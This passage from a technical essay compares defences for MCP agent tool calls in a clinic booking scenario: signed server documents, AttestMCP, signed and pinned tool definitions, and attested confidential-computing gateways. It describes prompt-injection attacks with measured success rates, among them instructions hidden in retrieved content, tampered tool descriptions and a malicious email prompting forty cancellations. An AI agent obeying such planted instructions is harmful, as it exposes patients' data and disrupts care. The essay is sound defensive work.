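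These large numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The developer tested his own product, and its design made the outcome almost certain. The host requires a tool's name to exactly match one on a short list, so 27,000 wrong names fail for the same reason as one. The forgeries failed because the model had no trusted private key, and a better model wouldn't have had one either. Metere makes both points himself. The tests do help rule out simple programming mistakes, such as trimming spaces before the comparison.

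A flaw exposed by the smaller test suite is more informative. An earlier version of the verifier didn't tie a document to a hostname, so Metere added check 9. Metere also ran the system against Google's live Gmail server, where it let a permitted tool through and blocked another before any network call. But that test went through the bridge, so it provides little evidence about checking documents signed by outside publishers.

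### Dividing the work between the gateway and the host

In Metere's design the host does everything. However, the admission check needs only the server's address and the required clearance level, so a gateway that can't read calls could run it. Metere doesn't describe this arrangement, but it seems compatible with the design:

1. The clinic's host asks the gateway for a connection to `booking.hospital.example`.
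2. The gateway looks up the level that the clinic requires for this server, fetches the document over a connection of its own and makes the nine checks.
3. If they pass, the gateway relays traffic between the host and the server. The host sets up TLS with the server directly and checks its certificate.
4. The host looks for `schedule_oncology_visit` on its list of permitted tools for that server. If the tool is there, the host sends the encrypted call.
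5. The gateway logs the time, the clinic, the server and the signer's key. The host logs the tool and the arguments.

The gateway company can see that the clinic contacted the booking server, which may be revealing in itself, but not that patient 48213 has an oncology appointment. The clinic has to set the required level once for the whole server, because if the host asked for SENSITIVE-PHI only when booking oncology visits, the gateway could infer the kind of appointment.

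The host could make all nine checks itself, but a gateway keeps approvals consistent across the clinic's hosts, and a compromised host can't switch it off. If the gateway is the only way out of the clinic's network, an attacker who controls a host can't connect to their own server and send it the patient list. This protection can fail where an approved server shares a web delivery network with other sites, because a compromised host may be able to name the approved server when it connects and a different one inside the encrypted request.

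The gateway also can't stop misuse of an approved server, such as the forty cancelled appointments. It can't require a receptionist's approval for a particular tool or keep an independent record of which tools the clinic used. Metere's host repeats the admission check at every call, but the gateway can't, because it can't reliably tell where one call ends and the next begins. It would have to repeat the check for each new connection or on a timer.

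The hospital group can do some of this instead, since its server has to read the call anyway. The clinic could ask for an access token that permits bookings but not cancellations. The server would then refuse `cancel_visit` even if an attacker controlled the clinic's host, and the gateway company would learn nothing extra. This seems to be the best reply to the argument for inspection, but it works only if the hospital group offers such tokens and enforces their limits. The group could also put cancellations on a separate server, which the gateway could refuse to admit, but the server's address would then reveal more about each call.

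### Certificates and message codes in AttestMCP

Metere's document identifies a server but doesn't protect individual messages. MCP has no built-in way to verify where a message came from or whether anyone changed it on the way. According to *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025), many developers add their own signatures or authentication codes. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, which would add both a server certificate and message authentication to the protocol.

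The certificate provides what Maloyan and Namiot call capability attestation. In the December 2024 version of MCP that they studied, a server declared during the opening handshake what kinds of service it offered. These could include tools, readable data and "sampling", in which the server requests a response from the host's model. Nobody verified the declaration, and a server that had declared only readable data could later send sampling requests. In AttestMCP, an outside authority signs a certificate that lists the server's identity, its permitted capabilities, and issue and expiry dates.

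A capability here is a broad category, so the hospital group's certificate would show that its server may offer tools but wouldn't name `schedule_oncology_visit`. A gateway could therefore check the certificate without learning which tool the clinic was calling. But the July 2026 revision of MCP removed the handshake, so AttestMCP would need some adjustment.

AttestMCP authenticates each message with an HMAC, a short code computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver has the same key, so it recomputes the code and checks that it matches. Each message also includes a timestamp and a random number to stop an attacker from recording a valid message and sending it again later. The client rejects any message that is more than 30 seconds old or repeats a number in its record, which holds up to 1,000 recent numbers per server.

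A gateway that can't read calls can't check these HMAC codes, because the calculation needs both the message and the key. If the gateway had the key, it could also forge messages, since the same key creates and checks the codes. The codes would be more useful against a gateway that terminates the TLS connection. Such a gateway could change the date of an appointment. If the server and host shared a key that the gateway didn't have, the server would notice the change, but the gateway could still read everything.

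AttestMCP has two further parts. It labels sampling requests so that the host can distinguish them from the user's own, and it asks the user before data passes from one server to another. Maloyan and Namiot tested the whole package on 847 attack scenarios with five servers and three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. All three are now old. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Attack | Ordinary MCP | With AttestMCP |
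|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in retrieved content | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attacks that spread from one server to another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling requests | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 milliseconds once the client had stored the certificate, which is far less than the time a model takes to respond.

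The drop from 52.8% to 12.4% isn't good evidence for checking credentials alone, because Maloyan and Namiot don't report a test of the certificates and message codes without the other measures. They attribute the biggest improvements, against cross-server and sampling attacks, to the separation of servers and to the labels.

The cross-server figure is also puzzling. AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user before data crosses between servers, but its reported attack success rate of 8.7% is exactly what a separate comparison in the same paper gives for a strict ban on such transfers. In that comparison, asking the user gave 31.7%. The ban also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 94.2% to 61.8%. If the headline result depends on the ban, that reduction is a much bigger drawback than a few milliseconds of delay. The reported rates also assume that users read every permission request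 carefully, which Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge may not happen.

A later version of AttestMCP relies less on credentials. Its main defence, described in Maloyan's doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), is a permission table listing the tools and arguments allowed in a session, which the system fixes before the agent reads any untrusted content. According to the thesis, an HMAC confirms a message's source and integrity but not the intent behind the call. If a malicious email tricks the clinic's agent into making forty cancellations, all forty will have valid HMACs. The permission table could stop them, but whoever applies it needs the tool's name and arguments, so if the gateway is blind, the host or the tool server has to apply it.

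Maloyan reports a fall from 53.7% to 12.4% with the full set of defences. The starting figure differs from the earlier paper's 52.8% and matches a simple average of the first three attack types in the table, excluding sampling. The attestation step alone took less than 0.1 milliseconds per call.

### Who holds the keys, and who can withdraw approval

A valid signature is useful only if the signer can be trusted, and Metere leaves that judgement to the organisation running the host. The organisation can keep its own list of trusted keys, as Enclawed does, or build on an existing system such as X.509, the standard behind TLS certificates, or SPIFFE, which gives identities to programs inside a company's network. If the clinic uses an outside gateway, it should draw up the list itself. The keys on the list are public, so the gateway company can't use them to forge a document. The company could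 still ignore the list and admit a server the clinic never approved, but the clinic's host can catch this by repeating the checks.

Maloyan and Namiot would give the decision to platform companies such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains. Each would run a certificate authority and recognise the others' certificates. A commercial server would qualify by proving that it controls its internet domain. An open-source server would qualify through its link to a package registry account, and the maintainer's identity would be checked. This is convenient for a small clinic that can't investigate every publisher. But a certificate mostly establishes who the publisher is, and the clinic still has to decide whether to use that publisher's tools. The Postmark impostor had a real npm account, so he might have obtained a certificate unless the identity check stopped him.

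Approval also has to end at some point. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey that covers AttestMCP, treats freshness as a separate goal from authenticity, because a genuine statement can be out of date. Metere's documents are weak on freshness. A signer's key may have an expiry date, but the document itself has none, and revoking compromised keys is left for future work. If the hospital group's booking server were hacked, its document would stay valid. The clinic could remove the group's key from the trust root, but this would also cut off every other server whose document the group had signed with that key. A gateway would make this simpler, because its operator could take just the hacked server off the approved list and close any open connections to it.

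The example AttestMCP certificate in the paper lasts a year, which is far too long to wait for expiry after a break-in, so Maloyan and Namiot also propose shared revocation lists. Authorities would revoke a certificate within four hours in an emergency, such as a stolen npm account, and within 24 hours otherwise. Servers would attach a signed confirmation, refreshed every hour, that their certificate was still valid. These times are targets, and the system depends on competing companies agreeing to run it. The four hours would start only when somebody noticed the problem.

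Very few servers, if any, publish such credentials. Metere writes that public MCP servers publish no attestation documents, but doesn't give a count. Metere attributes this to the lack of a standard format and to server operators having little to gain until hosts check for the documents. It is unclear how far standardisation has got, because Metere's paper describes the proposal as not yet submitted to MCP's maintainers, while its acknowledgements refer to a companion proposal numbered 2809. Installation practices are also discouraging. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides and found that 73% told users to run code straight from GitHub without checking its integrity.

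Low adoption also weakens the checks for people who use them. AttestMCP has a permissive mode that accepts unsigned servers with a warning, and Maloyan and Namiot expect users to stay in it if most servers remain unsigned. The client will warn the user if a server that once showed a valid certificate later appears without one. But a malicious server that has never had a certificate looks the same as the many honest servers without one.

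For now, a clinic that wants this kind of check would probably have to sign its own entry for the hospital group's server, as Enclawed did with Gmail. A gateway could then enforce the clinic's decision without reading any calls, but the only evidence from the hospital group itself would be its TLS certificate.

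## The case for verifying tool definitions before any call is made

Signed admission covers the server but not the text that the server sends to the model. A hospital group's booking server could still pass every credential check after somebody rewrote the description of `schedule_oncology_visit` to ask for the patient's home address. Some designs therefore check the tool definition itself. The publisher signs the definition, the host verifies it when the tool list arrives, and later calls rely on a definition that somebody has already approved.

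The best reason to check tool definitions early is that a tool's description can do harm before anyone calls the tool. For example, an instruction hidden in the description of the transport firm's tool could change how the model uses the hospital group's tool. A gateway that inspects calls acts only after the model has read that instruction. Checking definitions also requires no information about patient 48213.

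Saving time is a weaker reason to verify tool definitions in advance. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) measured about 33 microseconds per signature check on an Apple M2 chip, so a host could repeat the check at every call without a noticeable delay.

### Signing a definition

Assay's *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026) gives the procedure step by step. Assay is a partly open-source project for checking MCP tools, and its specification is a draft. Take a definition with just two fields (a real one also needs a schema):

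```json
{
  "name": "schedule_oncology_visit",
  "description": "Book a visit using the patient number."
}
```

The publisher first has to put this into the fixed form that hashing requires. Field order isn't the only thing that varies. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, points out that JavaScript writes 1.0 as `1` while Python keeps it as `1.0`. Assay and Sharif both use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the fields, removes the spaces between them and fixes the format of numbers. The canonical form of this definition is 89 bytes long:

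```text
{"description":"Book a visit using the patient number.","name":"schedule_oncology_visit"}
```

The publisher computes the SHA-256 hash of this text, a string of 64 hexadecimal digits called *h*₁. It then puts a label in front of the text to identify it as a tool definition, adds the lengths of the label and the text, and signs the whole string. The label stops an attacker from reusing a signature the publisher made on another kind of document. Both sides must follow the format exactly. The label is 35 bytes long, but one example in the draft gives its length as 38, and a developer who copied that number would produce signatures that other programs reject.

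The publisher attaches the signature, *h*₁ and a key identifier to the definition. When the clinic's host receives the tool list, it does the following:

1. It removes the signature field, puts the rest into canonical form and confirms that the hash is *h*₁.
2. It looks up the key identifier, which is a hash of the public key, in the clinic's trust policy.
3. It verifies the signature with the key it found.

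A definition may also include the public key, for testing. An impostor could sign a definition with their own key and include that key, so Assay forbids verifiers from trusting a key merely because it came with the definition. The clinic must also set its policy to require signatures. Otherwise an attacker who can't forge the hospital group's signature can delete it, and the altered definition will be accepted as an unsigned tool.

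The clinic still needs a reliable way to get the hospital group's key. Assay's *ADR-011* (2026), a design record, describes a plan to replace long-lived keys with Sigstore, an existing software-signing service. A developer would log in with an ordinary account, such as one at GitHub or Google, and receive a short-lived certificate for that identity. A public log would record each signature. The clinic could then trust a named project or anyone with an email address at the hospital group's domain, although the second rule would let every employee sign tools. The record lists signing with local keys as delivered and the Sigstore version as pending. The Sigstore version is expected to add a delay of about 100 milliseconds per tool.

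### What happens when one word changes

Suppose that in June the description becomes "Book a visit using the patient address." The canonical text is now 90 bytes long, and its hash, *h*₂, looks nothing like *h*₁ because changing one word typically flips about half of the 256 bits.

If an intruder edited the text on the server without the signing key, the old signature no longer matches and the host rejects the tool. But if the hospital group made the change itself, or the intruder also stole the key, the new definition has a valid signature. The host can then detect the change only if it kept *h*₁.

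Keeping the old hash for comparison is called pinning. In Sharif's MCPS, an individual Internet-Draft dated August 2026, the host stores each hash under the combination of the server's address and the tool's name. The clinic's entry for `booking.hospital.example` and `schedule_oncology_visit` would contain *h*₁. The first time the host encounters a tool, it has no earlier hash to compare, so it pins the hash of any definition that passes the signature check. If the hash later changes, the host can alert the user and wait for confirmation, reject the tool, or accept the new version. Sharif recommends alerts at the scheme's lower trust levels and rejection at the higher ones.

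Pins and signatures expose different changes:

| Change | Pinned hash | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder without the signing key edits the definition | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| The publisher edits the definition | Exposes it | Does not, because the publisher signs the new text |
| The server goes back to an old signed definition | Exposes it if the host pinned the newer one | Does not |
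| Another server offers a copy of the definition | Does not, because the host has no pin for that server | Exposes it only if the signature names the intended server |
| The definition was harmful from the start | Does not | Does not |
| The server's code changes behind the same definition | Does not | Does not |

Assay's draft is particularly vulnerable to the reuse of old definitions. The date of signing is outside the signed text, so an attacker can attach a new date to an old definition. To guard against copying, MCPS lets a publisher include the address where a tool belongs in the signed text. If the transport firm's server offered the hospital group's signed definition, the addresses wouldn't match. Including the address is optional because some publishers want other companies to host their tools.

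The two drafts also differ in how much of a tool's definition is signed. Assay covers all of it, but MCPS covers only the name, description, input schema and publisher's address. Under MCPS, a server could therefore change a tool's display title, or label the tool as read-only, without triggering an alert.

Hashing more text leads to more interruptions, because a corrected typo changes the hash just as a planted instruction does. Staff who have to approve harmless changes every week will probably stop reading them. Showing the old and new wording side by side would help, but hidden Unicode characters change the hash without appearing on screen, so the host would raise an alert about two descriptions that look identical.

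### Versions and permissions in ETDI

ETDI, the 2025 proposal by Bhatt and colleagues, adds version numbers and permissions to the signed definition. Any change to the tool's wording, schema or permissions requires a new version, which the publisher must sign. After checking the signature, the host compares the definition with the last one that the user approved:

- If the tool is new, or the version number is higher than before, the host asks the user for approval.
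- If the version and the hash are both unchanged, it accepts the definition without asking.
- If the version is unchanged but the hash is different, it logs possible tampering and asks the user.
- If the version number is lower, it logs a warning and leaves the decision to local policy.

The last rule needs care because, in the published pseudocode, an older version that the policy doesn't block replaces the newer one in the approval record without a prompt to the user. An attacker could use this to bring back a definition that the hospital group had withdrawn.

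Permissions are OAuth scopes, short names for particular kinds of access. Version 1 of the booking tool might declare `appointments.write`. If version 2 also asks for `addresses.read`, the host can show the user the new scope, which is easier to judge than a changed paragraph. In the OAuth form of ETDI, an identity provider that the host trusts issues a signed token naming the tool, its version and its scopes. The provider can revoke the token if someone compromises the tool.

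Scopes restrict a tool only where some other system enforces them. They might stop the booking tool from opening the clinic's address book, but they can't control what the hospital group does with a patient number after receiving it.

Bhatt and colleagues published sample code and analyzed the attacks, but they didn't measure how many ETDI stops or how users respond to the prompts. They also propose an optional policy engine that decides whether to allow each call based on the tool, the intended action, the data involved and the context, such as the time and the stated purpose. Whoever runs that engine has to see many of the call details that verification at discovery was supposed to keep private.

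### Certificates for an agent's whole tool list

Zhou's proposal, from March 2026, puts the permitted tools in a certificate for the agent. It deals with an agent that gains new tools after someone has approved it. For every tool *i*, the certificate's issuer records an identifier *sid*, a version *ver*, a hash *h* and a set of permissions *P*. The certificate then contains one hash of the complete list:

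*H*(cert) = SHA-256(canonical({(*sid*ᵢ, *ver*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ, *P*ᵢ)}))

A verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current list and refuses access if the result differs. If a plugin gives the clinic's agent a web browser, the agent's certificate stops working and it needs a new one. The hash doesn't include the conversation or the user's instructions, so ordinary use doesn't change it. The verifier also checks that the certificate traces back to a trusted issuer, that the agent is within its limits and that nobody has revoked the certificate.

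These checks are fast. On the M2, hashing a list of 10 tools took 5.1 microseconds and hashing 100 took 51.6. According to Zhou, governing an MCP call takes about 0.62 milliseconds in total, most of it spent writing a log entry, whereas a typical call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds.

Zhou also ran a five-agent research assistant with real calls to Claude models. The system detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 630 normal tool calls. Ordinary OAuth detected none of the seven. However, each attack broke a rule that the system was built to check, and only two involved the tool list, one by adding a tool and the other by replacing one. This is good evidence that the software works as designed, but little evidence of how well it would stop an inventive attacker.

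Frequent updates are a practical difficulty. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year. Each takes under 100 microseconds of computing, but somebody also has to decide whether to approve the new version. Zhou suggests wildcards such as `web_search@^2.0`, which would presumably accept any release of version 2. This saves work, but those releases would no longer get the fresh approval that the certificate was meant to enforce.

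### What MCP has adopted

MCP does not appear to have adopted any scheme for signing tool definitions. Major changes to the protocol normally go through Specification Enhancement Proposals. The index of final and accepted proposals, whose latest entry is dated 5 October 2026, has no title about signing definitions and does not include proposal 2809, the companion to mcp-attested. The index leaves out proposals still under discussion, so work on signing may be under way.

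The July 2026 revision tightened MCP's authorization rules and added a standard way to trace a request across systems, according to *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), but neither change establishes who wrote a tool's description. The revision also made some of the signing proposals out of date. MCPS, for example, negotiates its security settings during the opening handshake, which MCP had removed more than three weeks before the date on Sharif's draft.

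Security guidance is ahead of the protocol. SAFE-MCP is a catalogue of attacks on MCP systems and defences against them, maintained by a special interest group of the Open Source Security Foundation. Its entry *SAFE-M-2* (2025) describes a defence in which a trusted authority signs each tool description and the host verifies it before loading the tool. The entry rates the defence's effectiveness as "High". A draft entry, SAFE-M-45, combines signed manifests, which list a server's tools, with cryptographic proof of the server's identity. The proof of identity matters because a genuine definition offers little protection if an impostor's server receives the calls.

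Pinning is easier to adopt because it doesn't need the publisher's help. The security firm Trail of Bits offers mcp-context-protector, an open-source wrapper that pins a server's configuration on first use and requires manual approval for updates. The clinic could use such a tool with the hospital group's server today. It would detect the wording change in June, but it couldn't show that the hospital group had written the March version.

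### What the gateway learns

Suppose the clinic's host does all the verification. It receives the tool list over an encrypted connection, checks the signatures and pins, and tells the gateway only that the tool it is about to call is approved. The gateway company doesn't learn the name `schedule_oncology_visit`, but it has to trust the host's report, and an attacker who controls the host can report an unchecked tool as approved. Bhatt and colleagues assume that the user and the host are trustworthy. This is reasonable for protecting a user from bad tools, but less so for a clinic that uses a gateway partly in case its own host is compromised.

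The host could send *h*₁ as evidence, but the gateway company could identify the tool from it, just as it could from a hashed name. A cryptographic proof could instead show that the definition is on an approved list without revealing which one it is.

The gateway could also verify the definitions itself. Microsoft's gateway specification includes such a check, which fingerprints each tool's description and schema and compares the result with a stored baseline. The gateway must read the tool list to do this, which reveals that the hospital group offers oncology bookings and flu jabs. If the calls themselves stay encrypted, the check doesn't reveal which of these the clinic uses.

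There are two complications. The gateway might need the clinic's access token to get the same list as the clinic, and that token might also let the gateway make bookings. A dishonest server could also send the gateway a harmless definition and the clinic a harmful one.

Dividing the work between the gateway and the clinic's host would deal with the second problem. The gateway could verify all of the hospital group's definitions and sign a list of the approved hashes. The clinic's host would download the whole list and check its own copy of each definition against it before showing the definition to the model. If a server sent the clinic a different version from the one the gateway approved, the check would fail, and the gateway still wouldn't know which tool the clinic called. None of the proposals above describes this arrangement, but it needs only ordinary hashes and signatures. However,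 the gateway couldn't block a single tool, so if one definition out of forty failed verification, it would have to block the whole server or rely on the host to leave that tool out.

In the basic version of Zhou's certificates, the verifier must see the agent's entire tool list to recompute the hash, including the tools from the transport firm and the text-message provider. Zhou acknowledges that this is a problem between organisations and offers a version in which the agent proves facts about its certificate while hiding selected parts. Verification then takes 13.8 milliseconds instead of 0.097, but that is still short compared with most tool calls.

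Hiding the list also makes misuse harder to detect. A compromised agent could prove that it has an approved list and then call a tool that isn't on it. A gateway that can read tool names would detect this, but one that can't would have to rely on the tool server or an uncompromised host to refuse the call.

### The code behind the definition

The main technical objection is that a signature on a tool's definition doesn't cover the program that runs when someone calls the tool. Nik Kale, an engineer, made this argument in a guest article for VentureBeat. The wallpaper tool that began uploading financial documents would still pass both the hash and the signature check, because its definition hadn't changed.

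One reply is to put more into the signed definition. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the tool's API contract, a formal description of the requests the underlying service accepts and the replies it gives. The hash would expose a change to the service's interface that was missing from the tool's description. It wouldn't expose the wallpaper tool's uploads, because a program can start copying files without changing the requests it accepts.

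Hashing a tool's source code catches more changes than signing its definition. Zhou's tool list does this for open-source tools, so replacing the program changes the certificate's hash even if the name and version stay the same. For closed-source tools, it hashes only the name, version and schema, and so misses the same changes as a signed definition. The hospital group's booking tool would probably be closed-source.

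Stacklok, a software company, applies the idea to servers that users run themselves. *From unknown to verified* explains that the company's ToolHive product can require that a server's container, a packaged copy of the program, came from a particular code repository and build process. For GitHub's MCP server, ToolHive checks for GitHub's official repository and the expected build workflow. If the container passes, the user has good evidence of where its code came from.

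The clinic can't use this check on the booking server because the server runs on the hospital group's machines. The group could sign a code hash and then run a different program, either deliberately or because somebody had broken in. The clinic would need remote attestation from the server itself to detect this. Siddique's cMCP, an open-source gateway that runs inside protected hardware, currently attests only the gateway, and its developers list the tool server as later work. A matching code hash also wouldn't fully determine the tool's behaviour. If the booking program reads the address for its confirmation emails from a settings file, someone can redirect every confirmation without touching the code.

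Kale proposes monitoring tools after the signature check, using a proxy between the host and the server. The proxy would confirm that the called tool is the one the agent accepted, compare each reply with its declared format, and stop any tool that contacts an undeclared internet address. He estimates that the lighter checks would add less than 10 milliseconds to a call. But a proxy on the clinic's side can't see the connections that a remote server makes to other machines, so the hospital group would have to run that check. The other two checks require the tool's name and the reply. If the gateway company ran them, it would learn about the oncology visit, so the clinic would have to run them on its own host.

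## The case for inspecting calls inside attested hardware

A gateway that reads the clinic's calls can stop the forty cancellations, but the gateway company can then read about patient 48213's oncology visit. Supporters of confidential computing think the clinic can stop the cancellations and keep the visit private if the program that reads the calls runs where the company operating the machine can't see the data.

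Some processors offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of memory that the hardware encrypts and isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators. On servers, the TEE is often a whole virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The gateway program would decrypt the call inside the TEE, apply the clinic's rules and re-encrypt the call before sending it on. The gateway company would supply the machine and the network connection, but its staff couldn't read the program's memory.

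Encrypted memory isn't enough by itself, because the company chooses which program to load. A TEE would protect a program that copies every patient number into the company's database just as well as one that doesn't. Before sending anything, the clinic needs remote attestation to find out which program is running.

### Who does what in remote attestation

RFC 9334, which the IETF published in 2023, divides the work into roles. Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, an individual Internet-Draft, applies them to the actions of AI agents. In the clinic's case they would look like this:

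| Role | Task | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own software | The gateway machine |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes of acceptable software | The gateway program's developer, or an auditor |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the reference values | A program that the clinic runs |
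| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The clinic's host |

One organisation can fill several roles, but the gateway company shouldn't control the verifier. As *TrustMee* (2026) summarises the framework, the verifier's owner sets the policy for judging evidence, so a gateway company that owned the verifier could approve its own programs.

Let *m* be the hash of the software loaded into the gateway's TEE. The exchange then goes as follows:

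1. The clinic's host sends the gateway a new random number *n*.
2. The gateway program creates a pair of keys inside the TEE. It gives the hardware *n* and a hash of the public key *pk*.
3. The hardware signs all three values with its own private key, producing the evidence *E* = Sign(*sk*_hw, (*m*, *n*, *H*(*pk*))).
4. The verifier confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, that the signature is valid, that *m* is among the reference values, and that *n* and *H*(*pk*) are the expected ones.
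5. The host receives the result and decides whether it is good enough for a medical booking.
6. If so, the host opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the private key matching *pk* can complete, and sends the call.

The random number prevents replay. Without it, the company could save the evidence on Monday, load a different program on Tuesday and send the clinic Monday's evidence, which would still have the correct signature and *m*.

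The verifier has to make this comparison, and not every verifier does. Sokolov tested Veraison, an open-source verifier, with a software imitation of a security chip. It rejected evidence when the measured software differed from the reference value or when Sokolov altered a single byte of the signed data. But the unmodified scheme Sokolov used didn't compare random numbers, so a clinic relying on it would need to add that check.

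### Tying the evidence to the connection

A new random number doesn't stop the company from presenting another machine's evidence. Suppose the company runs the honest gateway program on machine A, and a version that logs every call on machine B. The clinic connects to B, which passes the clinic's random number to A and sends back A's evidence. The evidence is genuine and new, so the checks on *m* and *n* pass, and the clinic sends the booking to B.

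The hash of *pk* prevents this attack. A's evidence contains the hash of A's public key, and the matching private key exists only in A's protected memory. B can forward the evidence but can't complete a connection that requires A's private key.

The IETF's SEAT working group is collecting requirements for combining attestation with TLS. In *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, Mihalcea (2026) calls binding attestation to the connection "paramount for all use cases" and cites a high-severity vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, as an example of what can go wrong without it. The document is a working group draft, unlike most of the Internet-Drafts discussed so far, but it only sets out goals and leaves the protocol for later.

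The draft also requires attestation to supplement ordinary certificates, not replace them, because the clinic still needs the certificate to know whose server it has reached. An impostor could install a genuine copy of the hospital group's booking software on their own server. The attestation evidence would be valid, because it shows only what the server is running, and patient 48213's details would go into the impostor's database.

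Evidence describes a machine at one moment, but a connection may stay open for hours. In one SEAT use case, an AI agent is about to make a payment or change a configuration over an existing connection. The other party would first receive new evidence, covering things such as current permissions, preferably without a new TLS handshake. The clinic's host could ask for this before every `cancel_visit`. Repeated checks would leave an attacker less time to change the software unnoticed, but Mihalcea acknowledges that they can't remove the gap entirely.

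The choice of verifier also affects privacy. In the "background check" model, the host sends the evidence to the verifier whenever it needs a result, so an outside verifier can see that the clinic is contacting this gateway, and when. In the "passport" model, the gateway obtains a signed result in advance and shows it to callers. The verifier doesn't learn about each caller, but the result may be older. A clinic that runs its own verifier can get a recent result without revealing to an outsider that it is contacting the gateway.

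### The clinic's call through Confidential MCP

Confidential MCP means running the gateway's policy check inside a TEE and producing a signed record of each call. cMCP, the open-source gateway mentioned earlier, implements this. According to AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, the software has been in developer preview since June 2026. If the gateway company ran it on a machine with SEV-SNP, the receptionist's booking would go through these steps:

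1. At startup, the gateway measures its installed code, its configuration and the clinic's rules, and the hardware's signed report includes the resulting hash. The rules are in Cedar, a language for access policies.
2. The clinic's host checks the report and sends the encrypted call. The company's network equipment carries only ciphertext.
3. The gateway decrypts the call inside the TEE and checks it against the rules. It can allow the call, refuse it or black out part of it. The clinic's rules might allow `schedule_oncology_visit` and refuse `cancel_visit`.
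4. The gateway encrypts an allowed call again and sends it to the hospital group's server, which decrypts it outside the TEE.
5. The gateway adds the call and the decision to a hash-chained log. It issues a signed record at the end of the session, or after each call if the operator has chosen that setting.

If everything works as intended, these parties and programs can read the following:

| Who or what | What is readable |
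|---|---|
| The clinic's host | The whole call and the reply |
| The gateway company | Network addresses, and the size and timing of messages |
| The gateway program in the TEE | The whole call, the access token and the reply |
| The hospital group's server | The whole call |
| Whoever holds the signed record | The tool's name, a data category, the decision and a hash of the rules |

With some fields left out, the record for the booking would look roughly like this:

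```json
{
  "trace": {
    "runtime": {
      "platform": "sev-snp",
      "measurement": "<hash of the measured software>"
    },
    "policy": { "bundle_hash": "sha256:<hash of the rules>" },
    "tool_transcript": {
      "call_count": 1,
      "entries": [
        {
          "tool_name": "schedule_oncology_visit",
          "data_class": "health",
          "decision": "allow"
        }
      ]
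    }
  },
  "signature": "<signature by a key held in the TEE>"
}
```

An auditor can check offline that the signing key belongs to the TEE and that the hash of the rules is the one the clinic approved. The record protects patient 48213's privacy much better than the audit entry in Microsoft's toolkit, because it leaves out the patient number and the date. AgenTrust describes these records as "privacy-preserving", but they still contain the revealing tool name. If the gateway company stores them, it learns much of what the TEE was supposed to hide. To prevent that, the clinic would have to receive the records itself and keep them off the company's systems.

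OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, developed the record format, TRACE, with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026) reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Automated builds often download the same package many times, so this figure doesn't show how many organisations use TRACE, or how many run it on suitable hardware. Siddique, who makes the public case for cMCP, is OPAQUE's chief platform officer.

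### What the clinic would need to check

Hardware-signed evidence doesn't guarantee that the company can't read the call. cMCP also accepts evidence from a TPM, a security chip that stores and signs measurements. A TPM doesn't encrypt the machine's memory, so the company could present valid evidence from a machine whose memory its staff can read. In automatic mode, cMCP checks for Azure's confidential virtual machines first, then for a TPM, and only then for SEV-SNP or TDX. The clinic should therefore specify which kinds of hardware it accepts. Siddique reports that the project's verifier has worked with genuine evidence from an Azure confidential machine and from a Google Cloud machine with TDX.

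Another difficulty is that the gateway measures its own code. A dishonest version could report the honest version's hash, because the hardware signs whatever value the software supplies in that field. The clinic also has to check the hardware's separate measurement of what the machine loaded at launch, which has to cover the program that does the later measuring. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a research system built on SEV-SNP that takes these measurements in stages. The hardware measures a small monitor program before launch, and the system then measures each further component as it loads.

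The private key for the encrypted connection must also stay inside the TEE. Otherwise, the company could decrypt the booking before the protected program received it. AgenTrust's overview describes a record-signing key that never leaves the TEE, but it doesn't describe a matching arrangement for incoming connections. Omega's evidence includes a hash of the public key that the user needs to set up encryption, along with the user's random number and a hash of the graphics processor's evidence. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a similar combination of key exchange and attestation for private chat with a model.

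Data can also leave the TEE by permitted routes, since a gateway has to send the call to the tool server. *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, the package page for an earlier version of cMCP, therefore can't be literally right in claiming that only the signed record leaves. AgenTrust's later description says that what the machine's operator and the network provider can read also depends on the rules for outgoing traffic. It also lists payload capture by performance-monitoring software as a remaining risk. If somebody configured such software to save messages for debugging, patient 48213's booking could end up in an ordinary log.

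### Attesting the tool server

Evidence from the gateway contains no information about the program on the hospital group's server. The server has to produce its own evidence about that program, which either the clinic's host or the gateway can check.

The gateway company could check the booking software without decrypting any calls, because evidence about the software contains nothing about patient 48213. It would request the evidence from the server over a separate connection and refuse to relay traffic if it didn't recognize the software.

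Archestra's *co browser attestable mcp server* describes an existing open-source server that uses SGX, Intel's technology for protecting a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. The server's TLS certificate contains the hardware's evidence and a hash of the TEE's public key, so a client can check both as it connects. According to Metorial's *attestable mcp server*, anyone can build the code and get the same measurements, which lets a user link the hash to source code they can read.

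If the hospital group keeps its code private, the clinic could learn only that the server was running the same program as last month. An independent auditor could review the code privately and sign its hash, but the clinic would then have to trust the auditor as well.

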